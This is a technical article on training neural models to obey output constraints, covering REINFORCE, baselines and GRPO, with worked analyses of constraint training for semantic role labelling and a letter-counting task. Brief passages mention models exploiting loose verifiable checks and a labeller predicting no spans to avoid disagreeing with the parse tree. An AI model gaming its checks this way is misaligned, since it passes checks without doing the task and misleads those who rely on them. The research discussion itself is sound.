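# Training neural models to obey declarative constraints with REINFORCE and violation penalties

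## How a violation score becomes a training signal

A declarative constraint specifies what a model's output must satisfy without specifying how to produce it. Two examples are "each role appears at most once" and "the program compiles". Neural networks learn mainly from pairs of an input and a correct output, and a network that fits these pairs well can still break rules that a specialist could write down in one line. In training with violation penalties, the model generates outputs, a checker (usually a short program) measures how badly each one breaks the rule, and a weight update makes the outputs that break it less likely.

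The update is the hard part because a checker's score doesn't show which way to move the weights. The usual solution is REINFORCE, an estimator that Williams (1992) named and analysed for networks with random outputs in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. In 2026, methods based on it are used to train large language models, an approach called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Unit tests, answer matchers and theorem provers score the sampled answers, and an algorithm called GRPO turns the scores into updates. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes GRPO as a natural default. The best-known results are in mathematics and code, where the check is nearly unambiguous, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out.

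### Two constraints and a missing gradient

*An Analysis under a Unified Formulation of Learning Algorithms with Output Constraints* (Song and Lee, 2024) compares training methods on tasks that include two small enough to check by hand. One is semantic role labelling, in which a model marks which words play which part relative to a verb. In "The committee sent the author a letter", the committee is the sender, the author the recipient and the letter the thing sent. The constraint allows each core role at most once per verb, so a checker can detect a violation, such as two senders, just by counting roles.

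The other task is artificial. The model rewrites strings made of the blocks az and bz, turning every az into za and every bz into bbb, so azbzbz becomes zabbbbbb. The constraint requires the output to contain exactly three times as many b's as the input. This is much weaker than requiring the correct output, since bbbbbb would also satisfy it for the input azbzbz.

Neither check has a useful gradient. Suppose the role labeller gives the tag "sender" a probability of 0.51 for some word and picks it as the likeliest tag. If a tiny change to the weights moves the probability to 0.5101, the chosen tag and the number of duplicate senders stay the same. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing weight updates, needs a slope, but the violation score is flat almost everywhere and jumps where one tag overtakes another. Probabilistic soft logic addresses this by turning the rule itself into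 arithmetic on the model's probabilities. REINFORCE keeps the rule unchanged and uses the average violation score over the model's possible outputs, which changes smoothly with the weights.

### Deriving REINFORCE

Write p(y|x) for the probability that the model gives to output y on input x, and ∇ for the gradient with respect to the model's weights. The violation score g(y) is zero when y satisfies the constraint and positive otherwise. The average score over the model's own outputs is

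E[g(y)] = Σ p(y|x) g(y),

where the sum runs over every possible output. The weights enter only through p(y|x), which is smooth, while g(y) is a fixed number for each y. Differentiating therefore gives

∇E[g(y)] = Σ g(y) ∇p(y|x).

Nobody can compute this sum directly. An output of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁷ possible values. Sampling does not help yet either, because the terms are not weighted by p(y|x), as an average over samples requires. The missing factor comes from the derivative of a logarithm: ∇log p(y|x) = ∇p(y|x) / p(y|x), hence ∇p(y|x) = p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x). Substituting this into the sum gives

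∇E[g(y)] = Σ p(y|x) g(y) ∇log p(y|x) = E[g(y) ∇log p(y|x)].

The right-hand side is an average under the model's own distribution. We can estimate it by drawing n outputs, running the checker on each, and averaging g(y) ∇log p(y|x) over the draws. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it equals the true gradient on average. Backpropagation only has to differentiate the log-probability, so the checker can be any program.

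Williams wrote the rule for a reward r that the network should maximise, which here is −g(y). Each weight changes by α(r − b)e, where α is the learning rate, b is a baseline and e is the derivative of the output's log-probability. The name REINFORCE abbreviates the formula: "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor x Offset Reinforcement x Characteristic Eligibility". The technique is also called the likelihood ratio method, and *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria* (Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor, 2012) describes it as the basis of all policy-gradient algorithms. These algorithms improve a randomised policy by following an estimated gradient.

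For a sequence, log p(y|x) is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, so every token of a violating output receives the same penalty. If the labeller tags thirty words and one duplicate sender causes the violation, the other twenty-nine tags are penalised too. These errors cancel out because tags that did not cause the violation also appear in outputs that satisfy the constraints, but this takes many samples. Williams reported that REINFORCE was generally very slow even when it succeeded, and slower still when a single reward arrived at the end of a long episode.

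Subtracting a baseline can reduce the noise. A baseline is a number b that may depend on the input or on earlier training but not on the sampled output. Its contribution to the average gradient is

E[b ∇log p(y|x)] = b Σ p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x) = b Σ ∇p(y|x) = b ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities always sum to one. Replacing g(y) with g(y) − b therefore leaves the expected gradient exactly as it was and changes only the scatter around it. The reward after this subtraction, and after any rescaling, is the advantage.

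Penalising only the violations still gives an unbiased gradient estimate. Let g(y) be 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, so that E[g(y)] is the probability of a violation. By the same identity, the gradient of this probability is the average of ∇log p(y|x) over all samples, with zeros in place of the samples that satisfy the constraint. The log-probability gradients of all outputs average to zero, so pushing the violating outputs down is, on average, the same as pushing the satisfying ones up.

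In code, the average has to run over all n samples, including those with a score of zero. An implementation that drops the satisfying samples and divides by the number of violating ones estimates the gradient of the logarithm of the violation probability instead. That objective can be sensible to minimise, but its gradient is far larger when violations are rare.

### The recipe

Put together, one training step on an input x goes as follows.

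1. Sample n outputs from the model.
2. Run the checker on each output.
3. Turn each result into a violation score g(y).
4. Normalise the scores: subtract a baseline and, if wanted, rescale by length, by how often violations occur, or by the spread of the scores.
5. Multiply each normalised score by the gradient of that output's log-probability, and average over the n samples. This is the gradient of the constraint loss.
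6. Multiply it by λ, add the gradient of the task loss (the ordinary supervised loss on labelled examples), and take a descent step.

Steps 1 to 5 need no correct answer, so they can also run on unlabelled inputs. The multiplier λ sets the weight of the constraint against the task. Tamar and colleagues give the classical justification for using a penalty, which is that the solution of the penalised problem approaches that of the strictly constrained one as the penalty's weight grows. Many systems keep λ fixed, and some adjust it during training.

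The reward in step 3 can be binary, based only on whether the output passes, or graded, so that it also reflects how badly the output fails. Song and Lee give r = 1 − 2g as an example of a graded reward, where g is a normalised error count between 0 and 1. When an instruction has several constraints, the grade can be the average of the individual scores, as in *Beyond the Trade-off* (2025). A response that fully meets three of four constraints and misses the last gets 0.75.

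Grading helps most at the start of training, when every sample fails but only some fail badly. It also means that training minimises the average score instead of the violation rate. In the letter task, for example, the input azbzbz requires six b's in the output, and g could be the number of missing b's divided by six. A model that always writes five b's has an average score of 0.17 and a violation rate of 100%. A model that writes six b's in 80% of its outputs and none in the rest has an average score of 0.2 and a violation rate of 20%. The graded reward therefore favours the first model, even though it never satisfies the constraint. This may be acceptable for a length target, where a near miss can be good enough, but not for code generation, where a program that almost compiles is useless.

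### Rare violations, rare successes

A model with only two possible outputs, one that violates the constraint and one that satisfies it, shows how noisy the signal can be. The model has one parameter, the logit z, which a softmax turns into the violation probability p = eᶻ / (eᶻ + 1). Williams used this same unit, with a logistic function and a random binary output, as a running example.

The derivative of p with respect to z is p(1−p), which is the true gradient to be estimated. The derivative of log p is 1−p, and the derivative of log(1−p) is −p. With a penalty of 1 on violations and no baseline, the estimate from a single sample is therefore 1−p with probability p, and zero otherwise. Its mean is p(1−p), which equals the true gradient. Its variance is p(1−p)³, so its standard deviation is √(p(1−p)³).

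At p = 0.9 the gradient is 0.09 and the standard deviation is 0.03, a third of the gradient, so even a single sample gives a strong signal. At p = 0.01 the gradient is 0.0099 and the standard deviation is about 0.098, ten times the gradient. On average, 99 samples in 100 contribute nothing and the other one contributes 0.99, a hundred times the correct value. Averaging n samples divides the standard deviation by √n, so reducing it to a tenth of the gradient takes 12 samples at p = 0.9 and 9,900 at p = 0.01.

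If satisfying samples instead receive a reward of 1 and violating samples receive 0, the single-sample gradient estimate is −p with probability 1−p, and zero otherwise. Its mean is −p(1−p), the same gradient with the opposite sign because training now maximises. Its standard deviation is √(p³(1−p)), which is 0.27 at p = 0.9 and 0.001 at p = 0.01. Learning is now difficult when p is near 1 rather than near 0, because only the rare satisfying samples produce a nonzero gradient estimate.

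| Violation probability p | Size of true gradient | St. dev., penalty on violations | St. dev., reward for satisfying | St. dev., penalty minus its mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.001 | 0.098 | 0.098 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.098 | 0.001 | 0.098 |

The last column shows that using the mean score as the baseline can increase the noise. With a baseline b, the standard deviation is |1−p−b| √(p(1−p)). Setting b to the mean score p removes all noise at p = 0.5, barely changes it when violations are rare, and makes the standard deviation eight times larger at p = 0.9. The best baseline here is 1−p, which removes the noise completely. Williams had already noted that the variance-minimising baseline is not the mean reward and is harder to estimate. However, the noise cancels completely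 only because there are two outcomes. In a real model, one satisfying output may be a correct labelling and another an empty one, and because their gradients point in different directions, no single baseline cancels both.

The values in the gradient column also shrink as p approaches 0 or 1, so the training signal is weak at 0.01 or 0.99 even with unlimited sampling. A fixed λ that was strong enough to halve a violation rate of 50% may do little to reduce a rate of 1%.

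For the same model, the gradient estimate is wrong if training scores only the decoded output, the one that greedy or beam search returns, instead of random samples. At p = 0.3 the decoded output always satisfies the constraint, so the model is never penalized, although three in ten random samples violate it. At p = 0.6 the decoded output always violates the constraint, and the estimate is 0.4 where the true gradient is 0.24. The derivation above requires random samples, and in Song and Lee's experiments sampling did better than decoding on all three tasks and tended to improve as the number of samples grew. Still, if users see only the decoded output, they never see a violation from the model with p = 0.3, so a violation rate means little unless we know how the outputs were generated.

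### Advantages from a group of samples

Language models usually get their baseline from several outputs for the same prompt. Earlier practice trained a second network, the critic, to predict the reward, at the cost of another model about as large as the one in training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which drops the critic. It samples a group of G outputs for each prompt, scores them, and gives output i the advantage

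Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the group. Every token of the output gets the same advantage. The full algorithm also limits how far one batch can move the probabilities, but on the first update after sampling it is REINFORCE with this weight.

Subtracting the group mean only rescales the gradient by a constant, although the mean includes the output's own reward and so seems to break the rule that a baseline must not depend on the sample. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that it equals subtracting the mean of the other outputs' rewards and then multiplying by (G−1)/G, a factor that the learning rate absorbs. Dividing by the standard deviation, however, changes the objective.

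*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) derives the advantages for binary rewards in closed form. For large groups and a violation probability p, a satisfying output gets +√(p/(1−p)) and a violating one gets −√((1−p)/p). At p = 0.9 these are +3 and −0.33, so the rare successes get more weight. At p = 0.01 they are +0.1 and −9.9, so the rare failures get more weight. In the two-outcome model, the average gradient is √(p(1−p)) instead of p(1−p), a tenfold increase at p = 0.01. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) derives the same factor for a general model.

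The increase applies only when the group contains both passing and violating outputs. If all G outputs pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no training signal. This happens with probability pᴳ + (1−p)ᴳ, which for groups of eight is 43% at p = 0.9 and 92% at p = 0.01. When one output in eight violates the constraint, its advantage is −√7, or about −2.6, much smaller in magnitude than the −9.9 from the large-group formula. On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured success rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of groups with no training signal at 44% for G = 8.

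Graded rewards leave fewer groups with no training signal, because eight failed outputs rarely all get the same score. But they also let small score differences have large effects, because dividing by the group's standard deviation scales any spread to the same size. Two outputs that score 0.50 and 0.51 get the same advantages as two that score 0 and 1.

Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) says that the division creates a difficulty bias by giving extra weight to prompts the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, and removes it in a variant named Dr. GRPO. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes a drawback of removing it: a prompt with many failures and a few successes then counts for less, though it may be the most instructive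 one in the batch. The choice may matter less in practice than the dispute suggests. For a model with a billion parameters trained on grade-school mathematics, *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544 in two Dr. GRPO runs and 0.526 in one standard run. Those runs lasted only 80 steps, and the gap is about as large as the difference between random seeds. For constraints that a model already satisfies most of the time, the extra weight seems helpful, because it stops the penalty from fading as violations become rare.

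Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) also tested penalising only the failures, in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with seven billion parameters, on 7,500 problems with eight sampled answers each. One version learned only from wrong answers and another only from right ones. First-try accuracy on the test problems rose from 63.2% to 75.7% with penalties alone and to 74.1% with rewards alone, compared with 76.3% for GRPO. The difference was larger when the model had 256 tries per problem. The penalised model then solved 96.9% of the problems, the same share as before training, while the rewarded model solved 91.2%.

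Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones should in theory have the same effect, because the two probabilities sum to one, so the exact gradient for raising one is the same as for lowering the other. The difference must come from how training estimates and applies the gradient, since it uses eight samples per problem, averages the loss over tokens and makes several updates per batch. Zhu and colleagues trace the difference to individual tokens. Rewarding a sampled token lowers the probability of every alternative, including other good ones, while penalising it redistributes its probability among the alternatives in proportion to how likely they already were.

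Penalizing violations works only if the model's likely alternatives are good. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), penalties alone and rewards alone did about equally well where the model was already strong in the subject, but rewards alone were more robust where it was weak. The two-outcome model cannot show this effect because its only alternative to a violation is an output that satisfies the constraint. This matters for constraint training because a penalty doesn't specify which outputs should gain the probability that violations lose, and an untrained model's existing probabilities are a poor guide.

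### Staying close to a reference model

Something else has to keep the outputs sensible while the penalty does its work. A labeller that assigns no roles never assigns one twice. With labelled examples at hand, the task loss rules such outputs out. Language-model training often has no task loss at this stage, and the usual substitute is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, typically the model as it was before this round of training. The objective becomes

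E[r(y)] − β KL(model ‖ reference),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average over the model's own outputs of log p(y|x) minus the reference model's log-probability for the same output. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the trained model favours outputs that the reference finds unlikely. *DeepSeekMath* used β = 0.04 with 64 outputs per question. For runs of thousands of steps, the developers of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) periodically replaced the reference with the latest model, so that the penalty limited the speed of the drift more than its total extent.

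Liu and colleagues leave the term out. They argue that its purpose is to keep a model in the region where a learned reward model is accurate, and that a rule-based checker is accurate everywhere. This argument is reasonable for mathematics, where the check compares the final answer with the correct one, but much weaker for a constraint that many useless outputs satisfy. Mroueh keeps the term for this reason, citing earlier work in which models exploited verifiable constraints once the penalty was small. Similarly, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that checkers remove reward-model error but that an output can still pass the check without being correct. Such outputs are easy to find when the constraint is as loose as a letter count.

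In experiments from *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), REINFORCE without a reference penalty quickly reached high rates of constraint satisfaction, but the model drifted far from the original and its samples became markedly less diverse. A KL penalty limited this drift, but diversity still fell.

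## Semantic roles that must match a parse tree: normalising by violation frequency

Neural models for semantic role labelling need many labelled sentences, which few languages and subject areas have. Mehta, Lee and Carbonell (2018), in *Towards Semi-Supervised Learning for Deep Semantic Role Labeling*, tried to make up for missing labels with the constraint that a role labeller's outputs match each sentence's grammatical structure. They used the share of mismatches as a training signal.

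The labeller reads a sentence and one of its verbs, then tags each word. B-X marks the first word of a span with role X, I-X marks a later word of the same span, and O marks a word outside every span. In "John broke the window with a hammer", "John" gets B-ARG0 (the one who breaks), "the window" gets B-ARG1 and I-ARG1 (the thing broken), and "with a hammer" gets B-ARG2 and two I-ARG2 tags (the instrument).

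The network follows a design by He, Lee and colleagues (2017) in *Deep Semantic Role Labeling* and uses word representations from ELMo, a pre-trained language model. It computes a separate probability for each tag given the whole sentence, so the probabilities alone don't prevent I-ARG1 from following B-ARG0. Mehta and colleagues therefore use Viterbi search to find the most probable tag sequence that obeys the BIO scheme.

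The constraint requires every labelled span to be a constituent, one of the nested phrases into which a parse tree groups the words of a sentence. In the example, "the window" and "with a hammer" are constituents, but "the window with" is not, so a labeller that tags those three words as the thing broken violates the constraint. The rule is plausible because annotators built the role corpora by attaching roles to the constituents of existing parse trees. The checker only has to look up each predicted span in the tree.

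### The disagreement rate and its centring

Mehta and colleagues define the disagreement rate of an output as

d = (predicted spans that are not constituents) / (all predicted spans),

and centre it to get the score s = 2d − 1, which runs from −1 to 1. If ŷ is the output of the Viterbi search, the constraint loss is s(ŷ) log p(ŷ|x). For an output with four spans, minimising this loss has the following effects.

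| Bad spans | d | s | Effect on the probability of the whole output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | Raises it as strongly as a labelled example would |
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.5 | Raises it half as strongly |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | None |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.5 | Lowers it |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | Lowers it twice as strongly as with three bad spans |

In the second row, an output with one bad span in four violates the constraint, yet training surprisingly makes the whole output more likely, including the bad span. Training only lowers the probability of outputs with more than half of their spans wrong.

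Dividing by the number of predicted spans makes sentences with two arguments comparable to sentences with ten. But the denominator depends on the model's predictions. If one of four spans is bad and the model tags four more constituents as arguments, d falls from 1/4 to 1/8 although the bad span is still there. If the model predicts no spans, d is undefined (0/0), and an implementation that sets it to zero gives an empty labelling the best possible score.

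On labelled sentences the task loss works against empty outputs. The joint objective is

−α₁ log p(y|x) + α₂ s(ŷ) log p(ŷ|x),

where y is the correct labelling and the weights α₁ and α₂ are equal in all the experiments. The paper prints r in place of s in this formula, and elsewhere it sets r to 1 for a fully consistent output. Taken literally, the printed objective would train the model to avoid consistent outputs. Lee (2020), in *Injecting output constraints into neural NLP models*, a thesis that covers the same work, prints s.

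In the semi-supervised version, labelled sentences supply the first term, and sentences that have a parse tree but no role labels supply the second.

### Decoded outputs in place of samples

Lee compares this loss to REINFORCE, since the score stays fixed while the gradient passes through the log-probability. But REINFORCE requires a random sample, and ŷ is the single best output. Since s = 2(d − ½), centring the score subtracts a constant baseline of ½ from d. With random samples, this would not change the expected gradient, which would be that of twice the average disagreement rate. With a decoded output, the baseline no longer cancels. The gradient s(ŷ) ∇log p(ŷ|x) then estimates neither the gradient of the average disagreement nor the gradient of the decoded output's own disagreement, which is zero almost everywhere. With the baseline at ½, training lowers the probability of ŷ when d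 is above ½ and raises it when d is below ½.

This works well if every output is either entirely consistent or inconsistent. In the two-outcome model with a violation probability of 0.3, a plain penalty on the decoded output never applies, because that output satisfies the constraint. With centring, the decoded output has a score of −1, and the gradient with respect to the logit is −1 × −0.3 = 0.3. Random samples would give an average gradient of 0.42. Both gradients have the right sign, so the violation probability falls.

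Partial violations can reverse the sign of the gradient when it is computed from the decoded output alone. Suppose the model gives probability 0.6 to labelling A, which has one bad span in four and earns a reward of 0.5, and 0.4 to labelling B, which has no bad spans and earns a reward of 1. The decoded output is A, so the gradient with respect to A's logit is −0.5 × 0.4 = −0.2, and a descent step makes A more likely. Random sampling would give −0.2 in 60% of cases and −1 × −0.6 = 0.6 in the other 40%. The average is 0.12, which makes A less likely, as it should, because B is sometimes sampled and earns the larger reward.

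Partial violations were common. Lee measured disagreement on the test sentences where the same networks produced at least one bad span, excluding sentences whose correct labels conflict with the tree. Disagreement averaged 50.4% for a network trained on 1% of the labels and 44.9% for one trained on all of them, which correspond to average scores of 0.01 and −0.10. Violating outputs therefore receive almost no net penalty on average, while every consistent output receives the full reward.

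Most of the training signal therefore comes from raising the probability of outputs that the model already prefers and that fit the tree. This resembles self-training, in which a model treats its own predictions as labels, with the parse tree as a filter. The filter seems to work well. In Lee's results, the network trained on all the labels had an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall over labelled spans) of 84.4 on the whole test set but only 48.0 on the sentences with bad spans. For the network trained on 1% of the labels, the scores were 67.3 and 37.9. An output that fits the tree is much more likely to be right, so learning from such outputs makes sense even if the loss rarely penalises the others.

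Song and Lee instead say that the method generates a constraint loss only when the decoded output violates the constraint. Jay-Yoon Lee is an author of both papers, so the discrepancy is hard to dismiss as a misreading. If the weight is still 2d − 1, leaving out the consistent outputs removes nearly all of the useful signal, and an output with one bad span in four still gains probability. A method that only penalises violations needs a weight that is never negative, such as d itself. The thesis supports the printed formula, because it describes −s as a score that promotes consistent outputs and penalises inconsistent ones. The two accounts describe different algorithms, and anyone replicating the method would have to choose between them.

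Lee scores the model's ordinary output for computational reasons. Earlier methods searched for outputs that satisfy the constraint, or sampled from them, which can take exponential time when the constraint involves the whole sentence. Seven words with 130 possible tags each already allow about 6 × 10¹⁴ labellings. This is a good reason to check an output after the model produces it, but not a reason to prefer the decoded output to a random one. Drawing a random tag for each word also takes little compute, although the sampler would have to respect the BIO scheme, which independently drawn tags would often break.

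Song and Lee compared scoring the decoded output with scoring random samples on role labelling, under the rule that each core role appears at most once. With a graded reward and a fixed multiplier, the violation rate was 18.3% for the decoded output, 9.8% for one random sample and 20.3% for ten. Without constraint training it was about 20%. Sampling did better overall across their experiments, but here more samples did not consistently lower the rate, and the standard deviations over ten runs were three to four percentage points.

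Two changes would address the problem of partial violations without requiring sampling. The first is centring d on the model's current average instead of on ½. At an average of 0.21, an output with one bad span in four would then get a small penalty instead of a reward. The second is scoring each span separately. Since log p(ŷ|x) is a sum over words, the loss can penalise only the words in a bad span. Lee, Mehta and colleagues (2017) did this in *Gradient-based Inference for Networks with Output Constraints* when they enforced the same constraint at test time, dividing each bad span's penalty by the number of words in the span. Mehta and colleagues tried neither change in training.

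### Results with few labels

Mehta and colleagues used the English data of CoNLL-2012, a shared benchmark with 278,000 training examples and 25,600 test examples. Each example is a sentence with one marked verb. They trained networks on 1%, 10% and 100% of the labels, with and without the constraint loss. They then continued training the 1% and 10% networks trained without that loss, using the semi-supervised objective. The extra sentences came from the same corpus and had human-annotated parse trees but no role labels.

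| Share of labels | Training | F1 | Average disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Task loss only | 67.28 | 21.17% |
| 1% | Joint objective | 68.02 | 20.49% |
| 1% | Semi-supervised, best F1 | 68.86 | 19.38% |
| 10% | Task loss only | 78.56 | 17.01% |
| 10% | Joint objective | 79.09 | 16.25% |
| 10% | Semi-supervised, best F1 | 79.34 | 15.88% |
| 100% | Task loss only | 84.40 | 14.69% |
| 100% | Joint objective | 84.75 | 14.48% |

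On the same labelled sentences, the constraint loss raised F1 by 0.74, 0.53 and 0.35 points, with smaller gains as labels became more plentiful. This is expected if the tree supplies information that the network could also learn from labels. With 1% of the labels, the constraint loss reduced disagreement by only 0.68 percentage points, which the paper reports as a relative decline of 3.21%. A network trained on ten times as many labels without the constraint loss had a disagreement rate more than four points lower.

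The unlabelled sentences helped more, with gains of up to 1.58 F1 at 1% of the labels and 0.78 at 10%. Part of this came from the additional training, because F1 also rose by 0.48 and 0.30 when Mehta and colleagues continued training a control with the task loss alone. That leaves about 1.1 and 0.5 points for the unlabelled sentences. The comparison is inexact, because Lee gives a learning rate of 0.01 for the control and 0.05 for the semi-supervised runs.

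The number of unlabelled sentences mattered little. With 1% of the labels, an equal number of unlabelled examples gave an F1 of 68.45, five times as many gave 68.86, and ten times as many gave 68.61. The paper averages these results over several random selections of unlabelled data but reports no spread, so the difference between five and ten times may be noise. The 0.35-point difference at full data may also be noise.

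Mehta and colleagues also continued training with the constraint loss alone, adding a penalty on the squared distance from the original weights, which serves a similar purpose to the KL term in language-model training. With 1% of the labels, F1 rose by at most 0.46 points, about as much as with further supervised training, but disagreement with the parse trees fell to 19.93%, compared with 20.75% for further supervised training. The constraint loss therefore improves agreement by itself, but most of the accuracy gain appears only when it is combined with the task loss.

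None of these experiments separates the effect of the constraint from that of self-training. Some of the 1.1 points may come from the model learning from its own predictions. A control that raised the probability of every decoded output on the unlabelled sentences, whether or not it fitted the parse tree, would show how much the constraint contributes.

A language with few role labels is also unlikely to have hand-made parse trees. Lee repeated the semi-supervised experiments with trees from two automatic parsers, run on newspaper text, and kept only the sentences on which the parsers agreed. The gains fell from 1.58 to 1.29 F1 at 1% of the labels and from 0.78 to 0.45 at 10%. With all the labels, this version reached 84.87, 0.47 above the ordinary network. Automatic trees therefore preserved most of the gain at 1%, although that gain was modest even with hand-made trees.

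The gains were larger when the unlabelled text came from a new genre. Lee trained a labeller on newswire and then used unlabelled sentences from five other genres, one at a time. F1 improved by 1.25 to 3.12 points in four of them. On broadcast conversations, it rose from 68.05 to 71.17, while the share of sentences with a violation fell from 26.9% to 19.7%. On telephone conversations, however, F1 fell from 72.70 to 71.61 and the share with a violation rose from 19.1% to 20.2%. This could be because the loss mostly reinforces the model's own outputs, including its mistakes, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

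These networks date from before large pre-trained language models became dominant. *Syntax Role for Neural Semantic Role Labeling* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) notes that a few neural studies report syntax matters much less for role labelling, especially once such models are available. The results are therefore better evidence about the training method than about the value of parse trees today.

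### Correct labels that break the constraint

About 10% of the correct spans in the CoNLL-2012 data are not constituents of the correct parse trees. A labeller that made no mistakes would therefore have a disagreement rate of about 10%, and could reach zero only by getting some spans wrong. The network trained on all the labels has a rate of 14.69%, about five percentage points above that of a perfect labeller. One mismatched span is enough to put a sentence in conflict with its parse, so the conflicts affect more than 10% of sentences. Lee and colleagues had consistent parse information for only 81.25% of the test examples.

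Other rules about roles have the same problem. He et al. left out a rule on reference roles, which mark words such as relative pronouns that refer back to an argument, because correct labellings often violate it and enforcing it worsened the results.

Such conflicts do serious damage when a search enforces the constraint at test time. A* search, which He and colleagues used, builds the tag sequence from left to right and subtracts a penalty from the score of any partial labelling that breaks a constraint. It therefore penalises the correct labelling if that labelling contains a non-constituent. The next table compares ordinary Viterbi decoding with A* on networks trained without the constraint. For the last column, the researchers removed every parse tree that conflicted with its sentence's correct labels. The figures for 1% and 10% come from Mehta and colleagues, and those for 100% from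 Lee.

| Share of labels | F1, Viterbi | F1, A* with all trees | F1, A* without conflicting trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67.28 | 63.77 | 67.97 |
| 10% | 78.56 | 72.95 | 78.87 |
| 100% | 84.40 | 77.48 | 84.51 |

A* lowers F1 by 3.5 to 6.9 points when all the parse trees are used, and the best network loses the most. Removing the conflicting trees turns the loss into a gain of at most 0.7 points. This can't be done in practice, because finding the conflicts requires the correct labels.

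Training tolerated the same conflicts much better. All the gains in the previous section came from training data that still contained these conflicts. Mehta and colleagues report that raising the noise to 20% lowered F1 by only about 0.1. The thesis gives the same loss for noise of about 10%, so the exact noise level is unclear, but the loss is small either way.

The centring probably helps. Suppose the correct labelling has one non-constituent among four spans and the model predicts it exactly. The score is −0.5, so the constraint loss reinforces the correct answer, as the task loss does. Even if all four spans conflicted with the tree, the score would be 1 and the two equally weighted terms of the joint objective would cancel. The threshold of one half leaves many real violations unpenalised, but it also avoids penalising correct labellings that break the rule in one place.

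Mehta and colleagues conclude that enforcing the constraint in training is far more robust than enforcing it during decoding. But in their results, how strictly a method enforces the constraint seems to matter more than when it does so. They also tested gradient-based inference, which adjusts a temporary copy of the weights for each test sentence until the decoded output satisfies the constraint or the method reaches a step limit. Like A*, it works at test time, but it can leave a violation in place. With all the conflicting trees left in, it raised F1 from 67.28 to 69.85 at 1% of the labels and from 78.56 to 79.70 at 10%.

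This tolerance has a drawback. Lee found that, for the network trained on all the labels, gradient-based inference with conflicting trees raised precision by 1.48 points but lowered recall by 0.53, because the network tended to predict no span rather than an incorrect one. A missing span never disagrees with the tree, so this is a mild form of the shortcut that the disagreement rate allows.

With 1% of the labels, semi-supervised training followed by gradient-based inference reached an F1 of 70.95. This is 3.67 points above the ordinary network, compared with gains of 1.58 from training alone and 2.57 from inference alone. With 10% of the labels, the combination added 2.10 points without the conflicting trees and 1.65 with them. So if trees are available at test time, enforcing the constraint then improves F1 more than training on it. But these test-time results rely on hand-made trees, and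 He and colleagues found that the errors of automatic parsers prevented effective use of syntax during decoding. Training with the constraint avoids this problem because the labeller needs no parse tree for new sentences.

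## Reproducing a letter count: normalising by length

Parse trees sometimes contradict the correct role labels. Counting letters in an artificial translation task avoids this problem because every correct output has the required count. Lee and colleagues used such a task to test gradient-based inference, which corrects outputs at test time. Song and Lee later used a close variant to compare training methods. Both papers use the same formula to score a miscount, which divides by the combined length of the input and output.

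### Correcting a miscount at test time

In Lee and colleagues' version, every az becomes aaa and every bz becomes zb, so bzazbz becomes zbaaazb. The output must therefore contain three times as many a's as the input. They trained a small recurrent network on 1,934 strings of length 2 to 20 and tested it on strings of length 21 to 24. The network got every training string right. On the longer strings it still wrote only the blocks aaa and zb, but often with the wrong number of a's, so it had not learned how the count depends on the input.

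The penalty for a miscount is

g(y) = (3x − y)² / (m + n),

where x and y here stand for the number of a's in the input and output, and m and n are the two lengths. Lee and colleagues recommend dividing by length so that the penalty doesn't grow without limit on long strings, and report that this generally improved performance. In fact it only slows the growth. If an output lacks half its a's, doubling both strings quadruples the squared error and doubles the length, so the penalty still doubles.

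Gradient-based inference uses this penalty separately for each test input:

1. Copy the trained weights.
2. Decode an output with the copy, using the network's ordinary search.
3. Stop if g is zero or the step limit is reached.
4. Otherwise, multiply g by the gradient of the network's score for that output, add the gradient of a penalty on the distance from the original weights, take a descent step, and return to step 2.

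No step needs a correct answer, because the checker only compares the output with the input. Changing the weights to lower the score of one wrong output also tends to lower the scores of similar ones. The printed algorithm has the sign of the distance term reversed, so implementing it as written would push the copy away from the original weights.

Lee and colleagues note that their method resembles REINFORCE, with the decoded output as the action and the penalty as a negative reward. But their method aims to fix one output rather than improve an average over the model's outputs, and it stops at the first output that satisfies the constraint. Using the decoded output is therefore less of a problem here than in training.

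After at most 100 steps, 65.2% of the outputs that had failed the check passed it. The rest still failed, even though the rule is simple and the checker is exact. Accuracy on the initially failed cases rose from 75.2% to 82.4%. This must be accuracy per symbol, since an output with the wrong count is never entirely correct.

The method did better on syntactic parsing, where a network writes a parse tree as a series of commands. One rule there also requires a count, with exactly one "shift" command per input word. Lee and colleagues' best parser broke this or a related rule on 187 of 2,415 test sentences. Gradient-based inference repaired 93.6% of them and raised their F1 from 71.5 to 77.0. A beam search that kept nine candidates repaired only 26 of the 187, so the network rarely ranked valid outputs highly for these sentences.

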